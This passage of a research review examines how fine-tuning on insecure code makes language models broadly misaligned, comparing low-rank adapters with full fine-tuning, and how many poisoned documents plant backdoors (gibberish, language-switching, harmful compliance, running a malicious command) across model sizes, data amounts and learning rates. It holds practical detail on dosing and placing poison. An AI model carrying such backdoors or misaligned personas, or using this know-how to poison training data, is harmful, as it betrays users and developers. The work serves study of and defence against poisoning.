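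Drake and Eberstadt got their highest rate at rank 1, which seems to contradict this result, but the effect of rank in their experiments depended on the learning rate. Between ranks 1 and 64, misalignment fell at a learning rate of 0.00001 and rose from 0 to 5.1% at 0.000003. Cundy's low-rank adapters may have received too small a dose, so that a higher rank was needed to reach the peak. The location of the peak could also differ because the two experiments used different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, one specialised for code and one general.

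Cundy's result is also uncertain, despite the 54 training runs behind it. The misalignment rate was only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two evaluation questions, one asking for the model's wish and one asking how to make a quick buck. Most questions showed little or no misalignment at any rank, and a few showed other patterns. Above rank 192, Cundy had to store the model's weights at 4-bit precision to fit it into memory, and that change could have caused part of the decline at high ranks. Better-trained models also answered in code more often, and the coherence threshold tends to exclude such answers.

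Cundy had predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, reasoning that very small adapters can't learn anything and very large ones behave like full fine-tuning. The experiment could not directly test whether large adapters behave like full fine-tuning, because the software didn't support full fine-tuning of a model this large. Misalignment remained statistically significant at high ranks, which Cundy takes as evidence against limited rank being the only cause.

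### Full fine-tuning on the same data

Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using eight high-end graphics cards for each full fine-tuning run. Over four seeds and 3,200 answers, the instruct model (trained to follow instructions) gave misaligned answers 3.41% of the time after rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, and 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same examples. For the base model, which has had only pretraining, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. Insecure code produced clearly more misalignment than secure code with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

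Drake and Eberstadt tested most of the ordinary explanations for the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The original runs used different training programs and learning rates for the two methods. When the researchers trained LoRA through the full fine-tuning program at the same rate of 0.00002, 3.5% of the instruct model's answers were still misaligned, against 0.12% for full fine-tuning. A difference in how much the two methods learned doesn't explain the gap either. In the shared program, full fine-tuning ended at a higher loss than LoRA (0.20 to 0.22, against 0.16 to 0.17). Lowering the learning rate for full fine-tuning to 0.000003 brought the two losses level, and still only 6 of 800 answers were misaligned.

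The learning-rate control is less conclusive than the others. The table gives the one-epoch full fine-tuning runs on the instruct model.

| Learning rate | Final loss | Misaligned, of 800 answers | Coherent prose answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.277 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.00002 | 0.202 | 1 | 87 |
| 0.00001 | 0.178 | 7 | 429 |
| 0.000003 | 0.159 | 6 | 196 |

Misalignment was more common at the two lower learning rates, and the loss fell with each reduction in the rate. If all six misaligned answers in the last row were prose, they make up about 3% of the prose answers, the same share as the rank-64 adapter produced at its middle learning rate. As a rule of thumb, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning is a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. That would be about 0.000001 here, lower than any rate in the table, so these full fine-tuning runs may have used learning rates above the one that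 produces the most misalignment.

The best evidence against full fine-tuning passing through a misaligned phase as it learns the task comes from tests of the model during training. Drake and Eberstadt saved the fully fine-tuned model at eight points between step 11 and the end of the 750-step run and tested each version. None had a misalignment rate above 0.75% of all answers, including the version at step 11, which still answered mostly in prose. By step 20, 7.4% of the model's answers to a coding test were insecure, and its misalignment rate was zero.

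They also checked whether full fine-tuning fails to spread misalignment because it changes the weights too much. They added a penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values, and misalignment stayed at about 1% or lower at every penalty strength. But even the weakest penalty reduced the model's insecure-code rate from 9.9% to 1.1%, and the stronger ones reduced it to zero. Because the penalized models hardly learned the harmful task, this test provides little evidence about whether a smaller weight change that still teaches the task would spread misalignment.

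### Which way the weights move

The two methods also change the model in different directions. To measure this, Drake and Eberstadt averaged the model's activations while it processed misaligned answers and while it processed aligned ones, then took the difference between the two averages. They call the resulting direction the misalignment *persona*. Adding it to models that had not learned from harmful data made some of them misbehave, so the direction has at least some causal effect.

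They then used the cosine to measure how closely each kind of training moves the model along the persona direction. A cosine of 1 means movement straight along it, 0 means unrelated movement and −1 means movement straight away from it. For insecure code, the cosine was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. The weight changes showed a similar pattern. For rank-32 LoRA on insecure code, the part of the weight change along the persona direction was 3.7 times as large as chance would give, compared with 1.7 times for LoRA on secure code and about 1.4 times for full fine-tuning on either dataset.

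These numbers are partly circular, because the persona direction came from answers by models that LoRA had already misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt therefore built a second direction by instructing an untrained copy of the model to play an evil character and then an ethical one. LoRA's weight changes were hardly concentrated along this second direction, at no more than 1.5 times chance in any condition. When they measured movement on a fresh set of ordinary answers, every LoRA version of the instruct model had a slightly negative cosine with the original persona direction, and full fine-tuning remained the most negative at −0.21. The order of the methods is thus fairly secure, but the claim that LoRA moves towards misalignment and full fine-tuning moves away from it depends on which answers are used. Full fine-tuning moved the model away from the persona about as much on secure code as on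 insecure code, so that movement isn't a response to the harmful data.

### Why a smaller adapter might cause broader misbehaviour

Cundy and, a year later, Drake and Eberstadt proposed much the same mechanism. Training rewards any change that makes insecure code more likely. A narrow change would teach the model to insert a flaw when it recognises a coding request. A general change would turn the model into the kind of assistant that would harm its user, which would lead to insecure code along with much other harmful behaviour. Pretraining has already given the model a representation of such characters, so the general change may require movement in only a few directions, while the narrow one requires building something new. A low-rank adapter would then learn the general change because its rank is too low for the narrow one.

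Drake and Eberstadt tested the idea by nudging the model along the persona direction and measuring the change in training loss. Before fine-tuning, a nudge towards the persona reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so the nudge no longer helped, as would be expected if full fine-tuning had found a narrow solution. However, the slope on *secure* code before fine-tuning was −0.37, which means that most of the benefit came from something other than the security flaws.

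Interventions during training give stronger support. Describing the insecure code as a security exercise that the user had requested reduced misalignment under LoRA from 4.75% of all answers to zero. That description explains the flaws without a malicious character. In another experiment, removing the persona direction from the model's activations during LoRA training and restoring it afterwards left 2.0% of prose answers misaligned, compared with 5.1% when a random direction was removed instead. The model still learned to write insecure code.

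The mechanism is hard to reconcile with a result from Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They found that models can learn a narrow version of a harmful task, but they obtained it by adding a term to the loss based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. Such a term can penalise a model for changing its behaviour where it should stay the same. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances. If that holds everywhere, extra capacity shouldn't lead a model to the narrow solution, because training minimises loss and the general solution has the lower loss.

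Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions in another way, by training on one harmful dataset with varied learning schedules. They hoped some runs would fit the data equally well with less broad misalignment. They found no strong examples of a run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. At least for that dataset, this is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' view that the narrow solution is hard to reach by ordinary training.

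The insecure-code results partly disagree with Soligo and colleagues, who report that the narrower solution has the higher loss. Loss and misalignment both fell between ranks 1 and 64, so the narrower solution had the lower loss. But full fine-tuning at its main learning rate was narrower still and had a higher loss than LoRA, which matches their finding.

The inducer may account for much of the disagreement. Soligo and colleagues introduced datasets that cause misalignment more reliably than earlier ones, and according to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues used openly harmful text to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on a 14-billion-parameter model. Openly harmful advice may be so close to general malice that learning general malice fits the data best at any adapter capacity. Insecure code contains no stated ill will, so a large enough adapter may fit it better by learning a habit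 specific to code. This is consistent with Drake and Eberstadt's own runs, in which training on bad medical advice misaligned more than a fifth of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers under either method. If so, limiting the rank would increase misalignment for some inducers and make little difference for others.

An adapter's rank is also only an upper limit on how many directions it uses. Jason, who worked with Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney during the Astra Fellowship, found that optimisers which concentrate a LoRA update in fewer directions damage alignment more, and that encouraging a more even spread reduces the damage. This result, obtained without changing the rank, supports the link between few directions and broad misbehaviour. But model size and family seemed to matter very little in the same experiments, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found a sharp difference between 14 and 32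 billion parameters.

Capacity alone would predict the wrong trend with model size. At the same rank, a smaller model trains fewer parameters, so if a shortage of capacity pushes models towards the general solution, the 7-billion-parameter model should have been the most misaligned of the three. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the general solution has to be useful to the model as well as need little capacity. In the 7-billion model, a nudge along the persona direction left the loss on insecure code almost unchanged, with a slope of +0.024, so using that direction wouldn't have helped a constrained adapter. They treat this as tentative, because the internal values of the two models are on different scales and the slopes aren't directly comparable. The 7-billion model could still become broadly misaligned, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment in about 24%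 of answers.

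## Do larger models need more poisoned documents?

Larger models usually train on more text, so they need proportionally more poisoned documents if the effect depends on the poison's share of the data, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned documents.

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of several sizes. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents was also the same for each model, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the number from the effect of the share. Souly and colleagues set out to separate the two.

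### A gibberish backdoor at four sizes

They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. This gave 24 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. They trained each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

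Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the amount of training text at each model size and shows how many poisoned documents would make up 0.1% of that text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
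| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish backdoor partly because they could measure it on a model straight out of pretraining. To do so, they gave each model 300 ordinary text openings, with and without the trigger, and calculated the *perplexity* of what it wrote next. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is usually defined as

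$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1 in 30 has a perplexity of 30, which is roughly what the clean continuations scored. The measure of success was the increase in perplexity when the trigger was present. Souly and colleagues counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack, because by then the text had visibly degraded. The cut-off is a judgement, but the results don't depend on its exact position. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 at every size, while 100 documents didn't reliably backdoor any of the models.

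The experiment tested only three doses, so the final results can't rule out that one model needed 110 documents and another 240. Measurements taken during training are more informative, because a model halfway through its data has been trained on about half of its poisoned documents. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity starts to rise after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model, 100 to 200 in the 2-billion-parameter model, and 100 to 125 in the two largest. If there is a trend, it is that larger models need fewer poisoned documents.

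At the middle dose of 250 documents, the smallest model was the least affected. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the others, and the rise began only three quarters of the way through training. With 500 documents, perplexity rose together in all four models, so comparing sizes only at that dose would have hidden the difference. A dose of 250 is probably close to the minimum needed to affect the smallest model, and 500 is well above the minimum for all four.

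### Changing the mixture in one model

Pretraining a model from scratch for every question would have been too expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training). They resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model from step 71,000 of 143,000 and continued for up to 300 steps with poisoned documents mixed into the data.

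The new backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Each poisoned example contained a three-word trigger at a random point, after which a German translation replaced the next 300 tokens. A backdoor for answering harmful requests would have been closer to the real concern, but it can't be measured in a model that has had only pretraining, because such a model continues harmful text with more harmful text whether or not there is a trigger.

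Varying the share of poisoned examples between 0.1% and 5% made little difference to attack success. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even though those with a lower share had processed far more clean text.

Souly and colleagues put poisoned examples into every batch, every second batch or every fifth, and the examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly mattered, but the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. They hypothesise that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over about ten steps at 10% density and only two at 50%.

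This explanation also fits a test in which Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made entirely of poison. The attack worked well after four batches, or four training steps. Those batches contained more than 4,000 poisoned examples, whereas 250 poisoned documents were enough in the main experiment. The backdoors and models differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most examples in a densely poisoned batch are redundant.

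If the hypothesis is right, the main result may be that poisoning takes a fixed number of poisoned training steps, rather than a fixed number of poisoned documents. With batches the size of Pythia's, about 2 million tokens, the 600-million-parameter model would take about 5,700 steps and the 13-billion-parameter model about 124,000. At either size, 250 scattered documents would almost never share a batch, so the number of poisoned steps would nearly equal the number of poisoned documents, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the two explanations. In fine-tuning, the two numbers can differ because datasets are small and several poisoned examples often share a batch.

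Souly and colleagues used the all-poison batches to test whether earlier clean training protects a model. They applied the batches to checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, which had seen roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens. All three learned the backdoor equally fast. The learning rate normally falls during pretraining, which would have made the later checkpoints harder to poison regardless of their clean training, so the researchers fixed it at its lowest value for all three. When they repeated the test with the original rates, the number of batches needed was about the same, though the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

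Training a model on clean text after poisoning weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models with attack success rates near 100% and trained them on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The rates fell slowly, and at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in. One model's backdoor faded faster than another's at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Because they compared only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. But models that score the same at the end of an induction may still differ in how firmly they have learned the behaviour.

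This fading makes the result at 13 billion parameters more surprising. The 250 poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average in that model's training data, compared with 48 million tokens for the 600-million-parameter model. The larger model learned the backdoor even though it had over 20 times as much clean text between poisoned documents in which to forget each one.

### Fine-tuning with up to a hundred times more clean data

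The fine-tuning experiments test dilution over a wider range. Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct backdoor. They trained for one epoch with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00005, and repeated each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

They then searched for a simple formula that would predict the success rate from the number of poisoned examples, β, and the size of the dataset, n. For Llama the search returned

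$$\text{success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The requirement grows by roughly an eighth as the data grows a hundredfold, whereas it would also grow a hundredfold if it were a fixed share of the data. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit the same points, so this one is best treated as a summary of the range they tested.

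Batch size could be making dilution look less harmful to the attack than it is. With 1,000 examples and a batch size of 32, the whole run lasts about 31 steps, so 50 poisoned examples must share batches. With 100,000 examples, the run lasts more than 3,000 steps, and nearly every poisoned example gets its own batch. If poisoned examples have more effect in separate batches, adding clean data also helps the attack by spreading them out, which might offset some of the harm dilution does to it.

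The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo largely rule this out. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service with a batch size of 1, so each poisoned example had its own step regardless of dataset size. They taught it to answer in German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most of these data points come from only one to three runs, but a strong effect of dilution would still have been obvious. Dilution may matter elsewhere, as *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning set-ups in which both the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples per batch change the outcome.

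GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to obey harmful requests. Souly and colleagues can't say why, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, which might use LoRA or a different learning rate. The two models may also differ in size.

### Learning rate and position

The learning rate had a much larger effect than the clean data. On GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates. A fixed number of poisoned examples is therefore a fixed dose only if the learning rate suits each model. Developers commonly pretrain larger models at lower rates. If Souly and colleagues did the same, the learning rate changed along with size and clean data in their main experiment,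 and this probably made the larger models harder to poison.

The order of the data matters too. Poison worked best when Souly and colleagues mixed it evenly through the fine-tuning data. When they put it all at the beginning, the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and its success rate was close to zero after 100,000 of them. Poison at the end worked well with at least 100 examples. Twenty examples at the end failed, even though 20 at the beginning left a backdoor that survived some clean training.

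The researchers had not expected this and have no good explanation, but they guess that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a place from which the backdoor is harder to learn. In support of this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when it had first trained on 1,000 examples in total rather than 10,000. So the amount of clean data can matter when it comes before the poison. The effect also depends partly on the learning-rate schedule. When the rate fell steadily to zero during the run, late poison was much less effective because the last steps were small.

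### Size and clean data grew together

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that in pretraining, the number of poisoned documents needed did not increase "with model or dataset size". Anthropic makes the stronger claim that model size "does not matter" for success. But in the main experiment, model size and the amount of clean data grew together, both by about 22-fold, so it can't separate their effects.

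Suppose that the number of documents needed, N, rises with the amount of clean data D and falls with the number of parameters P:

$$N \propto \frac{D^{a}}{P^{b}}$$

Here a measures how much dilution protects a model and b measures how much more readily a larger model learns from each document. Compute-optimal training makes D equal to 20P, so the formula reduces to

$$N \propto P^{\,a-b}$$

A flat result implies that a and b are about equal. Both may be zero, in which case neither size nor dilution matters, or both may be large, with larger models learning much faster from each poisoned document and the extra clean text offsetting this. The difference doesn't matter in practice to an attacker, who has to deal with models as developers actually train them, but the two cases imply opposite answers to whether larger models are more susceptible.

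Souly and colleagues suggest that their finding agrees with earlier fine-tuning work by Dillon Bowen and colleagues, who concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. If clean data weakens the poison's effect even a little, larger models must be offsetting this by being more susceptible.

The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models trained on half and double data give a direct estimate of a, since model size stays fixed while the clean data grows fourfold. For both models, perplexity rose at about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the amount of data. If success depended on the share of poison, the number of documents needed would also grow fourfold. A 600-million model that needed at least 150 documents on half the data would need at least 600 on double, so the runs with 500 documents would have failed, but they succeeded. This is the best evidence in pretraining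 against the percentage view.

Dilution could still have a smaller effect. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise always fell between 150 and 250 documents. At most, the requirement could have grown from 150 to 250 as the data quadrupled, which would make a about 0.37. Over the 22-fold range of the main experiment, that would roughly triple the number of documents needed. Larger models would then have to be about three times as sensitive to each document for the overall requirement to stay the same. The true values may well be closer to zero, but the published curves don't exclude effects this large.

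Two of the same runs come close to isolating the effect of model size. The 600-million-parameter model with double data was trained on 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half data was trained on 20 billion. Perplexity began to rise after 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the smaller model and 100 to 200 in the larger. This is only weak evidence that the attack works better on larger models, because the two ranges overlap and the models differ in size by a factor of only 3.3.

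The fine-tuning results put a much tighter limit on dilution, but each of those experiments used a single model, so they can't show the effect of size. The missing experiment would train models of widely varying sizes on the same clean data and poisoned documents, then repeat this with more clean data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used such a crossed design to study memorised text, with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters each trained on 100 and 500 billion tokens, and found that dilution protects against memorisation. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that memorisation of biographies depended on their share of the training data. Neither result is about backdoors, but both make it risky to assume that only the number of documents matters for everything a model can learn.

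### What "near-constant" covers

The claim for pretraining is that teaching a model one gibberish backdoor took between about 100 and 250 poisoned documents, even as parameters and clean text both grew about 22-fold. This claim covers models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on compute-optimal amounts of data with the poison scattered at random. "Near-constant" here means that the number could differ by up to about 2.5 times between models. The claim for fine-tuning is that, for a given model and learning rate, the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed as the clean data grew up to a hundredfold.

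The figure of 250 documents is for an easy behaviour, since the model only has to learn to produce gibberish after one fixed phrase. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the training data did not, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that runs a malicious command. With 250 documents, the success rate after the models' later training was zero at each of three model sizes.

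Souly and colleagues also measured most of their backdoors before any safety training. They tested a simple version of safety training by fine-tuning the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor in Pythia almost disappeared. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced its backdoor. Whether a larger model would retain the same backdoor better is a separate question from how many documents it takes to plant one.

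Broad misalignment is further still from what these experiments tested. A backdoor counts as successful if the model repeats what it learned in training when it sees the same trigger, whereas a model trained on insecure code counts as misaligned only if it misbehaves on questions unlike anything in the harmful data. Model size may have different effects on how many examples a model needs to learn a behaviour and on how far that behaviour then spreads. In Drake and Eberstadt's runs, for instance, some of the adapters that learned the insecure code best were among the least misaligned. Giving every model 6,000 harmful examples is easy to defend as a starting point, since the number of poisoned documents predicts their effect far better than their share of the training data does. But Souly and colleagues' results don't show that 6,000 examples of insecure code are an equal dose for a 7-billion-parameter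 model and a 32-billion-parameter one.

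## When do model size or the amount of clean data still change the effect?

Fine-tuning experiments can separate the effects of model size and clean data, which Souly and colleagues' main pretraining runs couldn't do. A researcher can fine-tune models of many sizes on the same few thousand examples, including the same number of poisoned ones. Any difference in the results must then come from the models, chance, or how well the shared training settings suit each model.

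### One recipe for every size

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on about 5,000 examples plus 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the models classify hostile text as positive whenever it contained a certain phrase. On 13 datasets not used in training, the 3-billion-parameter model made this mistake more than twice as often as the smallest one. Its error rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for the largest model to exceed it. At this dose, these results therefore don't establish whether susceptibility keeps rising beyond 3 billion parameters.

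In attacks meant instead to disrupt every kind of task, the largest model was the least affected. The trigger lowered its scores by an average of 25.0 points, compared with 36.9 for the smallest model. That difference may be partly noise, since repeated runs with one mixture of poisoned tasks produced drops ranging from 8.0 to 43.5 points. Training settings also had a large effect within a single model. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's error rate on hostile text from 92.8% to 29.9%, a change about as large as the gap between the two smaller model sizes.

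A year later, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a much larger comparison. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned, so the doses were 25, 50, 75 and 100 poisoned examples. The poison taught one of three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, bias against a politician, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. A program scored each model before fine-tuning and after each of five epochs, and the outcome was the rise in score. For each behaviour they fitted

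$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \gamma_{\text{poison rate}} + \beta \log N$$

where N is the number of parameters. The α terms allow for differences between families and the γ terms for differences between doses. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the behaviour from the same data. The table gives β after each epoch, with the p-value in brackets (the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect).

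| Behaviour | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
| Political bias | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Insecure code in one year | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

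All the slopes are positive but shallow. If the regressions use the natural logarithm, as is usual, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests after five epochs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The slope for the backdoor, the behaviour closest to those in the pretraining experiments, was never statistically significant.

In Gemma 2, by contrast, larger models learned less, with estimated slopes after five epochs of −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for political bias. Bowen and colleagues put the probability that the true slope is negative at 96% for harmful requests, over 99.9% for political bias, and only 64% for insecure code. Because they singled out Gemma 2 after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate an unusual finding, they pulled its estimates towards those of the other families. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually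 easy to poison, rather than the largest unusually hard. Without Gemma 2, nearly all the slopes in the table become significant, but excluding a family because of its results makes the remaining trend look more regular than it is.

### What the shared recipe leaves open

All 24 models were trained using LoRA with rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.00005, but wider models generally need a lower rate for the same effect per step. The smallest model in the comparison, Qwen2-1.5B, has a width of 1,536, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen models have a width of 8,192. The rule for standard LoRA would give the large models about 43% of the small one's rate. Some of the positive slope could therefore come from each training step having a stronger effect on the larger models.

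Bowen and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, partly because LoRA keeps the share of trainable parameters roughly constant across models. But the share varies considerably over this range of sizes. If every linear layer had an adapter, rank 16 would add about 1.2% to the parameters of Qwen2-1.5B but only 0.3% to those of Qwen2-72B. The effect of this difference on misalignment is hard to predict, because a lower rank has increased misalignment in some experiments and prevented learning in others.

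The results by epoch don't settle whether larger models simply learn faster. If they do, the small models should eventually catch up, and the slope for harmful requests barely changed between the second and fifth epochs. But the small models had little chance to catch up, because the learning rate fell steadily to zero during training. The last three epochs together accounted for no more of the total learning rate than the first epoch alone. A longer run at a constant learning rate would be a better test.

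Because the total was fixed at 5,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects either. It does test whether model size matters more at some doses than others. After one epoch, larger models had learned more harmful compliance and political bias than smaller ones, and the gap was greater at higher doses. By the fifth epoch, the gap no longer grew with dose for harmful compliance, and for bias it shrank as the dose rose. The doses differed by only a factor of four, which may be too narrow a range to reveal a consistent pattern.

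### Ten to fifty poisoned examples

More recent fine-tuning experiments show less evidence of a size effect. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 5 to 250 of which were poisoned. Each run lasted one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00005, and they reported the median of three runs. They measured how often the trigger produced the short reply the models had learned, and how often harmful content followed, although no training answer contained any.

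In both models, the trained reply became almost universal between 20 and 50 poisoned examples, whatever the total amount of data. Above about 50 examples, the share of triggered answers with harmful content levelled off at 60% to 80%. The comparison is coarse, since a threshold of 25 examples in one model and 45 in the other would look much the same. The threshold also depended on what the rest of the data contained. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful prompts from the training set, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to learn the reply.

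In the same experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the trained reply at around 50 examples but barely generalised from it, producing almost no harmful content even with 400 examples. The three models therefore look equally susceptible if success means giving the trained reply, but GPT-3.5-turbo looks immune if success means producing harmful content. Emergent misalignment is more like the harmful content, so the threshold of around 50 examples may not apply to it.

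In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller dose, with 10 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 benign ones. They trained 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to work certain words into their answers on one kind of writing task. With the most effective version of the poison, eleven models did so more than 70% of the time. Across 864 combinations of model, task and poison, success was almost unrelated to size. The rank correlation was 0.05 after allowing for the other factors, and it was not statistically significant.

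However, that calculation groups the models into three size classes and does not account for model family. The result changes when models are compared only with others in the same family. The table gives average success rates over 16 versions of the poison on one writing task, for the families with more than one model.

| Family | Success rate by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 3B: 30.1%, 7B: 37.1%, 14B: 52.2%, 32B: 47.6% |
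| Qwen 3 | 4B: 33.7%, 8B: 46.5% |
| Llama 3 | 3B: 41.6%, 8B: 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B: 38.4%, 9B: 35.8% |

Success rises with size in two families, barely changes in Llama 3, and falls slightly in Gemma 2, which Bowen and colleagues also found to be an exception. This is weak evidence, because there are so few models per family and results differ by several percentage points between seeds, but it suggests that the two experiments' results are closer than their conclusions. Size may have a modest effect within a family, which differences between families easily hide. Mistral-7B, for example, averaged 25.9%, lower than any other model, including those with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

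Other choices mattered far more than size. The 12 models averaged a 78% success rate with one version of the poison and 13% with another, although both versions used ten examples. The training method also made a large difference, with an average success rate of 43.1% for LoRA and 4.7% for full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, which is the usual ratio of ten to one. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the signal from the poison by spreading it across more weights. But they didn't test other learning rates for full fine-tuning, so a rate that was too low could also explain the gap. The same doubt applies to the gap that Drake and Eberstadt found with insecure code.

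### Size and dilution in pretraining

Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor makes a model run a malicious command, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. Every model then received the same clean training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

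The table shows how often the finished models ran the command when given the more effective of two triggers. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of them contained the command. The last column gives the success rate for single answers.

| Parameters | At least one of 32 answers | Range over three seeds | Single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
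| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

The choice of measure changes how large the size effect appears. The 4-billion-parameter model was about 7 times as vulnerable as the smallest by the 32-answer measure, but over 70 times as vulnerable by the single-answer measure. Results varied so widely between seeds that the most vulnerable 0.6-billion run was more vulnerable than the least vulnerable 1.7-billion run. Even so, the averages also rose with size for the weaker trigger, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%. These results are stronger evidence for a size effect in pretraining than the gibberish experiment, because the amount of clean text was the same for every model.

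The experiment doesn't show at which stage size matters. Straight after pretraining, the three models ran the command on 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2% of prompts, with no steady trend, partly because they hadn't yet learned the chat format. The trend appeared after the first round of clean training. Larger models may have learned the backdoor better or, as the researchers suspect, may only have kept it better through later training. The learning rate complicates both explanations. All three models had the same peak rate in pretraining, 0.001, although the largest is 2.5 times as wide as the smallest, and the later stages also used the same rates at every size. A rate that is relatively high for the large model could strengthen the backdoor during pretraining and weaken it afterwards.

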